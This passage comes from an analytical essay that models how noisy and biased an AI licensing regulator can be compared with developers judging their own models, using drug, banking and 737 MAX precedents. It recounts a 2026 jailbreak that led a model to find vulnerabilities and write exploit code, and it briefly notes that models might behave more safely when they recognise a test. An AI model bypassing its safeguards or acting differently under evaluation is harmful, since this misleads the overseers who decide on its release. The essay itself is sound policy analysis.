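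One distribution with this property is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use for data with occasional extreme values. If the errors of both the developers and the regulator follow it, scaled so that a developer's standard deviation is still 1, break-even noise against ten developers is 3.29 at h = 2, 2.55 at h = 3 and 2.36 at h = 4, compared with 2.43, 1.36 and 1.17 for the bell curve. The eventual break-even depends moderately on α, and is 3.16 for α = 2 and 1.58 for α = 5.

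This helps the regulator only if developers make gross errors too. If only the regulator is prone to them, the standard deviation is a poor measure of its reliability. At h = 4, a regulator with s = 1 whose errors follow the t distribution approves 0.31 per cent of the time, about ten times the combined 0.03 per cent for ten developers whose errors follow the bell curve.

The American AI Security Act would have a similar effect, because it would allow automatic approval after a missed deadline. If the government missed the deadline for one application in a hundred, a harmful model would pass at least 1 per cent of the time at any harm level, however precise the reviewers were. At h = 4, this would be more than 30 times the rate for ten developers. For the most obvious dangers, preventing such lapses may therefore do more good than making ordinary reviews more precise.

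### Pooled evidence

A regulator can have less noise than a developer by averaging several independent assessments. If each is as accurate as one developer's, the average of k assessments has noise s = 1/√k. With ten assessments, s is about 0.32, and the chance of wrongly approving a model with h = 1 falls from 15.9 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

But assessors, like developers, share some errors. If a shared error makes up half the variance of each assessment, averaging all ten lowers s only to 0.74, and the chance at h = 1 is 8.9 per cent. Adding more assessors with the same shared error could not bring s below 0.71. A team that used a different test would help more than several extra people reading the same results.

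A regulator can also see evidence that rivals would not show each other. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so the partners can test both before broad release. If several developers did the same, the government could compare similar capabilities across companies, which none of those companies could easily do alone.

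But regulators may have limited expertise and limited access to information. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its recommendations on that assumption, and also assumes that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. On that view, a new agency could start with s well above 1 and still have a useful role. With s = 2, it would do better than ten developers at h = 2 but worse at h = 3.

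### Borrowed evidence and the gate

An agency with few testers of its own depends on what the applicant sends. One common format is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator receives it. The format draws on the developer's knowledge and makes the developer state its assumptions. Critics cited in the paper say safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write adequately and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

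If the regulator sees only the applicant's file, its estimate contains the developer's error plus any error it makes in reading the file. If the reading error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total noise is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12. If the reading error is as large as the developer's error, the total is 1.41, which exceeds the break-even of 1.36 at h = 3.

The larger problem is which files arrive. Developers that judge a harmful model correctly do not apply, so the regulator reads only files whose authors were too optimistic. At h = 2, at least one of ten developers applies 20.6 per cent of the time. What happens next depends on where the regulator gets its evidence:

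- If a regulator with s = 1 makes one judgment from evidence of its own, independent of the developers' errors, it approves 2.3 per cent of the time. The harmful model passes both stages with a chance of 0.206 × 0.023, or about 0.0047.
- If the regulator's single judgment shares some of the developers' errors, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 0.023, because the regulator must still make its own error for the model to pass.
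- If the regulator simply accepts each applicant's estimate, it approves whenever anyone applies, and the chance returns to 0.206.

The bound of 0.023 therefore protects the public only if the regulator forms one estimate of the danger that does not depend on who applies. Even partial reliance on the file increases the risk. If the regulator averages its own estimate equally with that of the most optimistic applicant, the chance of passing the harmful model rises from 0.0047 to about 0.013. Averaging two estimates usually improves accuracy, but here the second estimate comes from whoever overrated the model most.

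So a regulator should not treat the applicant's file as a neutral second opinion. It can still use the data in the file, particularly if it chooses or repeats some of the tests. The danger is in adopting the applicant's conclusion or relying on results that only the applicant selected.

### How often drug regulators disagree

Comparing two agencies' decisions on the same products gives some idea of the noise in a mature approval system. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) covers 107 new drug applications that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet's summary, the agencies agreed on 91 per cent of their initial decisions and on 98 per cent after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. The FDA later compared its decisions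 on generic drugs from 2017 to 2020 with the EMA's and found 95 per cent agreement, though it did not check whether companies had sent both agencies similar data.

These percentages do not show that random error is small, because agencies that approve most applications will often agree by chance. Two agencies that each approved 95 per cent of applications at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time. The figures also leave out weak drugs that companies dropped before applying, and random error would show most in doubtful cases like these.

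The disagreement was not all random, either. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, counts eight drugs that the EMA approved and the FDA at first declined, and one with the opposite result. If the agencies had been equally strict and differed only by chance, nine disagreements would have split at least that unevenly about 4 per cent of the time. Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* attributes the differences mainly to the agencies drawing different conclusions about effectiveness from the same data, or to companies submitting different clinical data. Only the first cause could be random error in judgment, and part of it may be a lasting difference in standards.

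Agreement can also hide errors that both agencies make. The EMA suggests that joint groups, in which experts from the two agencies discuss subjects such as cancer drugs, statistics and inspections, may have helped to align their science. If shared methods lead both agencies to overrate the same drug, their decisions will agree and comparing them won't reveal the error.

More recent comparisons show that differences in approvals are easy to mistake for differences in judgment. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) traced 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, the EMA had not authorised 271 of them (33 per cent) for the same use. It had refused only nine, and companies had withdrawn another 11 applications during review. Ding and colleagues infer by elimination that companies never submitted most of the others to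 the EMA, perhaps for commercial reasons.

*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved first, through an expedited route, between 2019 and 2023. The evidence was thin, as 34 of the 39 main trials had no comparison group, and all but one had fewer than 200 patients. The EMA still approved 28 of the treatments later. Its data cut-off was often later too, by a median of 136 days, so the two agencies did not always see the same results even when they relied on the same trial.

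These studies don't give a value of s for an AI regulator, because they compare regulators with each other, while s compares the regulator's error with a developer's. They do suggest that established agencies can reach similar decisions when they have the same kinds of evidence. An AI regulator would start without decades of clinical trials behind its methods, so its judgments would probably be less consistent.

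### When the reviewer is a matter of chance

Noise also arises within an agency when the result depends on which official gets the file. In many technical fields, patent offices assign applications to examiners with little regard to merit, so examiners with many cases should receive about the same mix. Economists have found that some examiners still grant patents much more readily than others, and they use the chance assignment to estimate what a patent is worth to its owner.

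In the model, each examiner has a bias, but an applicant who cannot choose the examiner faces that bias as noise. Suppose that half of an AI regulator's reviewers have a bias of +0.5 and half have −0.5, with s = 1 for each. At h = 1, their chances of approving a harmful model are 30.9 and 6.7 per cent, so random assignment gives 18.8 per cent, somewhat above the 15.9 per cent for unbiased reviewers. If one reviewer of each kind assessed every model and the agency averaged their assessments, the biases would cancel and the chance would fall to 7.9 per cent. An agency could therefore learn about its noise and reduce it by giving some applications to two reviewers who do not see each other's conclusions.

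### The June 2026 restriction of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government stopped the distribution of two frontier models, then reversed its decision within three weeks. Both models were already in use, so this was more a recall than a licensing decision, but it shows that a single authority can change its mind about the same product.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being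 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who made a weaker claim, that the government had been told several times and did not object.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios reports that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing any details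 of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could access the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

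On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The reversal partly followed a real change in the product. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones, and says it stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business'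 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. This wording is consistent with the government believing that its first decision was right and that the danger had since fallen.

Other evidence suggests that the first decision overrated the danger. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios the response seemed out of proportion to the report. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers had used known vulnerabilities and deliberately flawed code, and had found no new vulnerabilities. More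 than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when the order went out, and the new classifier explains only a small part of why the government changed its view.

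The officials' case has some merit, however. Amazon's technique might have led to more dangerous abilities if someone had pursued it further, and weaker models' success on the same examples does not rule that out. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). But he said that another part of the department had made the assessment, and that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, notes that no report of an expert-led evaluation accompanied the order. Much of the contrary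 evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome.

Some of the change may have had little to do with danger. Relations between the administration and Anthropic had broken down earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September the Commerce Secretary said he now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked." Compliance can be evidence of safety if the requests concern safeguards. But if a decision depends on how well a company gets on with officials, that is an error in the model's terms, because the ruling changes when the true value of release has not. The Center for American Progress, which criticises the administration's approach, accepts that the restriction itself may have been legitimate.

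On the public evidence, the order of 12 June looks more like a hasty overestimate of the risk than a sound response to new information. Amazon's report was new, but it seems to have added little to what thousands of hours of testing had already shown. The decision to lift the controls had a better basis, since it followed more than two weeks of joint work and a specific repair. If the first order was a mistake, it was an overcautious one and users lost access for less than three weeks, but the same random error could have led to a mistaken approval that nobody could reverse.

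One reversal is still weak evidence about s. Suppose that a regulator judged an unchanged model with h = 1 twice, independently. It would contradict itself 26.7 per cent of the time if s = 1 and 42.7 per cent of the time if s = 2. A contradiction is therefore only 1.6 times as likely from the noisier regulator, and the real model did change between the two rulings. A useful estimate would need many cases and the reasons for each decision. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, report that the department reserved the right to impose the requirement again, but Spencer Fane finds no criteria for doing so in the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* adds that, a few days after the executive order of 2 June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which removes one of the few records outsiders could use to measure the government's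 consistency.

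## How much leniency cancels the regulator's advantage

An unbiased regulator never approves a harmful model more than half the time, no matter how large its random errors are. A lenient regulator will approve it more than half the time if it overrates the value of release by more than the harm level. With enough leniency, it does worse than the developers, however many there are.

Break-even bias is the leniency at which the regulator makes a catastrophic release error exactly as often as N unbiased developers. Setting 1 − Φ((h − b)/s) equal to 1 − Φ(h)^N and solving for b gives:

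b = h − s · Φ⁻¹(Φ(h)^N)

At h = 3, all ten developers judge correctly 98.66 per cent of the time. On the bell curve, 98.66 per cent of errors fall below 2.21 standard deviations. A regulator with s = 1 therefore matches the developers when an error of 2.21, rather than 3, is enough to make it approve. The difference, 0.79, is the amount of leniency that cancels its advantage.

| Harm level h | Break-even bias, 5 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers |
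|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 6.41 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.27 |

The tolerance shrinks as harms become easier to see, and a short approximation shows why. Far from the centre, the height of the bell curve at x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Moving the threshold from h down to h − b therefore multiplies the regulator's chance of error by about e^(hb), as long as b is small compared with h. Having N developers instead of one multiplies the chance by about N. The two effects are equal when e^(hb) = N, which gives:

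b ≈ ln N / h

For ten developers, ln N is 2.30, so the approximation gives 0.77 at h = 3 and 0.58 at h = 4, close to the exact values. Because the tolerance depends on the logarithm of N, increasing the number of developers from ten to a hundred only about doubles it at high harm levels.

### Why the average highest error misleads

The highest of ten errors averages 1.54, but the leniency that cancels the regulator's advantage depends on h. At h = 3, a regulator with a bias of 1.54 would approve the harmful model 7.2 per cent of the time, more than five times the developers' 1.3 per cent, so a smaller bias is enough to cancel the advantage. At h = 1, the same regulator would err 70.5 per cent of the time and the developers 82.2 per cent, so the regulator could be somewhat more lenient and still do better.

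Comparing only average errors is misleading because it leaves out how much the errors vary. The regulator's error has a standard deviation of 1, while the highest of ten developers' errors has a standard deviation of only 0.59. So even if the regulator and the developers as a group are equally lenient on average, the regulator will more often make the very large error that releases an obviously dangerous model.

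The average is nearly right for a count of errors across many cases. If all harm levels were equally common, the regulator would make fewer errors in total as long as its bias stayed below 1.51. Weighting each error by h lowers the limit to 1.32. Low harm levels dominate both totals, so neither figure is much use for judging a regulator whose main job is to stop the gravest cases.

These results assume that errors follow a bell curve. If large errors instead follow a power law with exponent α, ten developers match the regulator when (h − b)^−α = 10 · h^−α, so b = h(1 − 10^(−1/α)). For α = 3 this is about 0.54h, and the tolerated bias grows with the harm level instead of shrinking. With the t distribution of the previous section, the exact tolerated bias is 1.39 at h = 2, 1.82 at h = 3 and 2.31 at h = 4. A moderately lenient regulator still does better in that case because gross errors are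 common enough among ten developers.

### When the developers are lenient too

These figures compare a biased regulator with unbiased developers. Schuett and colleagues instead assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. In the model, this mismatch works like a lenient bias.

Suppose every developer has the same bias, d. Each then errs as often as an unbiased developer would at a harm level of h − d. Writing B(x) for the break-even bias against unbiased developers at harm level x, the regulator's tolerance becomes:

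b = d + B(h − d)

If all ten developers are lenient by 0.5, their chance of a catastrophic release error at h = 3 rises from 1.3 to 6.0 per cent. The regulator can then be lenient by about 1.45, or 0.95 more than the developers, before it loses its advantage. Its limit rises by more than 0.5 because the developers' leniency also makes the harm look smaller to them. If the developers are instead strict by 0.5, the regulator can be lenient by only 0.17.

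One lenient developer is enough to change the comparison. If nine developers are unbiased and the tenth is lenient by 1, the group's chance at h = 3 is 3.5 per cent and the regulator's tolerance is 1.18.

B(x) is always positive, so a regulator as lenient as the developers still makes fewer errors than they do. At h = 3, if the regulator and all ten developers are lenient by 0.5, the regulator errs 0.6 per cent of the time and the ten developers together err 6.0 per cent of the time. Industry influence therefore cancels the regulator's advantage only if it makes officials more lenient than the companies or stops them from forming their own judgment.

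### A bias that nobody knows

Nobody knows how lenient a regulator will be before it starts work, so we can treat its bias as a random draw with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ (tau). For a single decision, the unknown bias adds to the noise, giving a total standard deviation of √(s² + τ²). With s = 1 and τ = 1 the total is 1.41, and the regulator errs 1.7 per cent of the time at h = 3, slightly more than the ten developers' 1.3 per cent. At h = 2 the regulator still does much better, erring 7.9 per cent of the time against the developers' 20.6 per cent.

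Strictness and leniency are equally likely here, but leniency raises the regulator's chance of error by more than strictness lowers it. At h = 3, leniency of 1 raises that chance from 0.13 to 2.28 per cent, while strictness of 1 can lower it by at most 0.13 percentage points. The uncertainty τ that cancels the regulator's advantage falls from 2.2 at h = 2 to 0.9 at h = 3 and 0.6 at h = 4.

American practice in 2026 gives outsiders little basis for guessing even whether a regulator would be too strict or too lenient. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the executive branch can block a model or pull it from the market without publishing criteria, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. It reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".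 A regulator of this kind could be strict with a company it distrusts and lenient with one it likes. Publishing criteria and reasons would narrow the range of biases that applicants and the public have to allow for, though it would not guarantee a lower average bias.

### Strictness as a remedy for noise

A regulator that knows its judgments are noisy can compensate by demanding a larger margin of safety, which is a negative bias in the model. The formula for break-even bias gives the size of the margin.

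| Harm level h | Break-even bias against ten developers, s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.92 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.79 | −1.43 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.58 | −2.83 |

At h = 3, a regulator with s = 2 must set its bar about 1.43 higher than an unbiased one to match the ten developers. A more precise regulator, with s = 0.5, can set its bar 1.89 lower than an unbiased one and still match them.

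No single margin works in every case. The noisy regulator that raises its bar by 1.43 would still approve a model with h = 4 about 0.33 per cent of the time, ten times as often as the developers would release it. It could raise the bar further, but it would then block useful models more often. Choosing the margin also requires an estimate of s, which a new agency that has made few decisions does not have.

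### Two sets of examiners for the same banks

An agency's leniency is hard to measure because companies often choose their regulator, so a lenient agency may attract a different kind of company. In American banking, state and federal regulators can be compared on the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, state officials have alternated with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in examining many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. State and federal examiners use the same rating scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (most troubled).

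*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rotated on a fixed schedule regardless of a bank's condition, so neither group should have examined weaker banks on average. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of the harsher ones, while state examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. The two groups differed most on management quality, the part of the rating that depends most on judgment.

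Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened the rating by about a third of its usual variation within one bank. That variation includes real changes in the bank's condition, so the gap is probably more than a third of the random error alone, but it would have to be considerably more to reach the break-even bias of 0.79 at h = 3. The comparison is loose because the gap is between two regulators' ratings, not between a rating and the bank's true condition.

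State leniency was associated with later bank distress. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40 per cent more likely to become severely distressed later. Stricter federal supervision did not slow lending growth, at least in the short run. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that proving causation would require further assumptions and that the ideal number of distressed banks is not zero. The version of *Inconsistent Regulators* published in 2014 concludes cautiously that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

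State regulators disputed some of the data. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that they also objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the two sides being compared. Among the banks that the deposit insurer examined, the 2012 version of the study attributed 65 per cent of downgrades to the insurer, and the 2013 version attributed 60 per cent. The size of the gap therefore depends somewhat on the analysis, but its direction was the same in both versions.

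The study's findings on what caused leniency are the most relevant to an AI regulator. The local economy had the strongest influence. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment made state examiners about 50 per cent more lenient relative to federal ones. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient, while the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. An examiner who misses a problem gives a better rating, so inexperience leads to leniency rather than just random error. Someone who missed a dangerous ability when testing an AI model would likewise judge the model safer than it is.

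Evidence of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, was weaker. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that capture could explain some of the differences, but they found no support for it in the 2013 version. Measures of corruption in a state did not predict leniency, and examiners in lenient states moved to jobs in finance less often. State examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient for each standard deviation increase in bank size. This could be because states charge fees in proportion to a bank's assets, but large banks are also harder to understand and employ more local people.

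### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulatory capture is the central charge in the best-documented recent failure of a licensing system, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's design and management and also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture.

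Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the checking. By 2016 they handled 87 per cent of the certification work, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

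The committee described how this arrangement kept some evidence from the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and found the condition catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised employee agreed to the plan. FAA officials later approved the removal of MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had redesigned the software to move the tail more forcefully.

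These events could reflect either regulatory capture or missing information. Agency managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, as they did over lightning protection on another aircraft, which supports the charge of capture. But an agency that never receives the worst results will be lenient even if its staff are fully independent. The audit quoted in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* points more to missing information. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

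Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also criticized the FAA's relationship with Boeing. Its staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, even during the recertification that followed the crashes. The case shows the direction of the bias more clearly than its size. Investigators chose it because two aircraft had crashed, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which carried out the audit, notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record.

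### Tests that flatter the model

An applicant can make a regulator lenient by choosing which results it sees, even without influence over officials. Suppose a developer runs k independent tests, each as accurate as one developer's judgment, and submits only the most favourable. If the regulator takes that result at face value, it approves a harmful model whenever at least one of the k tests is wrong by more than h. The chance of this is 1 − Φ(h)^k, the same as for k developers acting separately. With ten tests, the regulator has no advantage over ten developers, because its decision also depends on the most favourable of ten results. Requiring developers to register every test in advance and report all the results would remove this source of leniency.

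AI models may themselves be a source of error. If a model recognises a test and behaves more safely during it than in use, the result makes release look better than it is. There is a distant parallel in the bank study. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' reported profits, expenses and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination, which suggests that banks adjusted their books for the tougher examiner. They noted that this would make the measured gap between the examiners too small. A model that could tell a test from ordinary use could change its behaviour without advance notice.

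Developers rely on similar tests, though, so the resulting bias would affect both sides. If it makes everyone lenient by 0.5, both the regulator and the developers err four to five times as often at h = 3, but the regulator's chance of error is still about a tenth of theirs. The regulator would err more often than the developers only if they knew much more about the model's real behaviour, for instance from records of its training or internal use, and did not share it.

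### Blame for approvals and refusals

Blame is often thought to make regulators stricter. When an approved product kills people, the victims can be identified and the official who approved it has to explain the decision. The House investigation of the 737 MAX lasted 18 months and involved five hearings and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. People who would have benefited from a product that never appeared usually do not know it, and nobody holds hearings on their behalf. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse approval in doubtful cases. This is a plausible source of strictness that could offset some of a new agency's noise, though it could also produce too little strictness or too much.

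The bank study suggests that blame does not always work this way. A state examiner's decision to downgrade a bank was visible and could reduce local jobs and credit, while the damage from leniency came later and could have many causes. Examiners were most lenient when local conditions were worst. An AI regulator might face similar incentives when a large company applies to release its main product. A refusal would bring immediate complaints from customers, investors and the company, as the order against Anthropic's models did in June 2026, while the harm from a mistaken approval might appear years later. Blame may therefore make a regulator strict towards small or unfamiliar applicants and lenient towards the most influential ones, whose models are also likely to be the most capable.

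### The pressure on developers

Defenders of licensing reply that whatever makes a regulator lenient affects companies more. The 737 MAX case supports them. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator. After the first flight, it gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. FAA officials had no comparable stake in the delivery date, and the pressure reached them largely through Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

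Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect a large bias among AI developers. In the paper's model, two rivals decide when to deploy a very powerful system that might cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each knows that if it waits, the other may deploy and expose it to the same danger. The harm from a catastrophe therefore counts equally against leading and following, so only the prize for being first affects the choice between them. Both rivals deploy earlier than someone acting for society would, and may do so even when they expect deployment to do more harm than good.

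Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the second company gets almost nothing and that the race has already begun. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Companies that release ordinary AI models can often earn a good deal from second place, so the pressure on them should be weaker than in Tan's race. But if competition made all ten developers lenient by 2, at least one would release a model with h = 3 82.2 per cent of the time, as often as unbiased developers would release one with h = 1. A regulator could then be lenient by as much as 3.9 before it did worse than the developers.

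The reply is less convincing if the government also wants to win the race. The rivals Tan describes can be countries as well as companies, and a national regulator that fears losing to a foreign competitor may share the developers' bias. If it is also lenient by 2, it approves the same model 15.9 per cent of the time. That is far better than the developers' record, but over a hundred times the rate of an unbiased regulator.

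## What changes when every release depends on the same judge

A regulator that wants its country to win the AI race is equally lenient with every application. How lenient it is is all that matters when ten developers have the same dangerous capability, but if they submit ten different models, it also matters that a single flaw in the regulator's methods can affect all ten.

Suppose each of the ten models is harmful at h = 2. Either each developer judges its own model, or one unbiased and equally accurate regulator judges all ten. Assume every developer applies for a licence, and nobody can resubmit a refused model or take it to a rival regulator. Each model then gets one judgment with a 2.3 per cent chance of error, so the expected number of bad releases is 0.23 under both arrangements. Related errors change how often several bad releases happen together, but not this average.

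### Persistent and case-by-case error

The earlier comparison of ten separate models assumed that the regulator judged each one independently of the others, which is only partly true of a real regulator. Some of its error is persistent, meaning it is the same in every case, as when a safety test misses one kind of danger or a rule sets a limit in the wrong place. The rest is case-by-case error, which differs between applications. For example, one team of testers may happen to try the prompt that reveals a problem while another does not.

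The formula for developers who share errors also describes this regulator:

error on model j = √ρ · P + √(1 − ρ) · eⱼ

P is now the persistent error, which applies to all ten models. Each eⱼ is the case-by-case error on one model, and ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from P. Unlike the unknown bias in the previous section, persistent error does not add to the total noise, which stays at 1.

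| Persistent share of the error variance | Expected bad releases | Chance of at least one | Two or more | Three or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 20.6% | 2.1% | 0.13% | practically zero |
| Half | 0.23 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0.006% |
| All | 0.23 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

If none of the regulator's error is persistent, it does exactly as well as ten independent developers. If all of its error is persistent, it effectively makes one judgment and applies it ten times, so it blocks all ten harmful models 97.7 per cent of the time and releases all ten the other 2.3 per cent.

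The risk therefore depends on the number of independent judgments, which can differ from the number of judges. Ten developers who run the same test and read the results the same way belong in the bottom row of the table. An agency that gave every application to a new team with its own methods would belong in the top row.

Most agencies probably make some errors that vary from case to case and some that repeat across applicants. Because they are legally expected to treat similar applicants alike, they write down rules and reuse tests, which reduces case-by-case error but repeats any flaw in the rules. Assigning reviewers at random has the opposite effect, because a consistently lenient reviewer then judges only some of the applicants.

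The chance of two or more bad releases is highest in the middle row, more than twice that of either extreme, so a mixture of the two kinds of error is not always a safe compromise. A moderately lenient flaw makes several mistakes at once much more likely, even though it doesn't let every harmful model through.

### When shared error helps and when it hurts

Whether persistent error makes society safer depends on how damage grows with the number of bad releases. If any one of the ten models could start a pandemic that destroyed civilisation, a second bad release would add almost nothing to the harm. In that case, only the chance of at least one bad release matters, and a fully persistent error lowers it from 20.6 to 2.3 per cent.

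Other harms grow faster than the number of bad releases. One model that helps criminals attack hospital computers might cause a bad month that emergency staff and security companies could manage, but ten at once might overwhelm them. If damage rises with the square of the number of bad releases, ten do a hundred times as much harm as one. The expected damage is then 0.27 units with case-by-case error, 0.59 with the half-and-half mixture and 2.28 with fully persistent error. A shared judge with fully persistent error therefore leads to about eight times as much expected damage as ten independent judges. Damage that simply adds up, such as ten separate products that each injure their own customers, falls between these two cases, and persistence makes no difference to the expected harm.

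Relying on one judge also affects access to useful models. Suppose the ten models are beneficial, each with a true value of +1. An unbiased judge with s = 1 has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly blocking any one of them. If the error is fully persistent, the regulator has the same chance of blocking all ten. If half of the variance is persistent, that chance is about 0.5 per cent. Ten independent judges would block all ten only about once in a hundred million times.

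This matters most when the public needs only one of the ten to get through. Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) gives the example of the photocopier. When the technology became feasible, almost all the major office equipment companies except Xerox failed to see a market for it. If there had been only one company in the business, photocopying would probably have come later. Sah suggests that unfamiliar ideas are especially likely to be lost this way, because even experts find it hard to explain them to one another and have few past cases to compare them with. New AI capabilities are often unfamiliar in the same way.

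### The same average with wider swings

Sah writes mainly about political authority, comparing societies that divide important decisions among many fallible people with those that give them to a few. In his investment example, a society splits its wealth equally among several managers who act independently. Their returns are partly random, and abler managers tend to do better, but nobody can reliably tell in advance who they are. A single manager with all the wealth would have the same expected return as the group, but the result would vary more because no other managers would dilute the effect of a bad one.

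The number of bad releases among the ten models always averages 0.23, but its standard deviation is 0.47 when errors are case-by-case and 1.49 when they are fully persistent. The ratio between the two standard deviations is the square root of ten, as it would be for one investment manager compared with ten.

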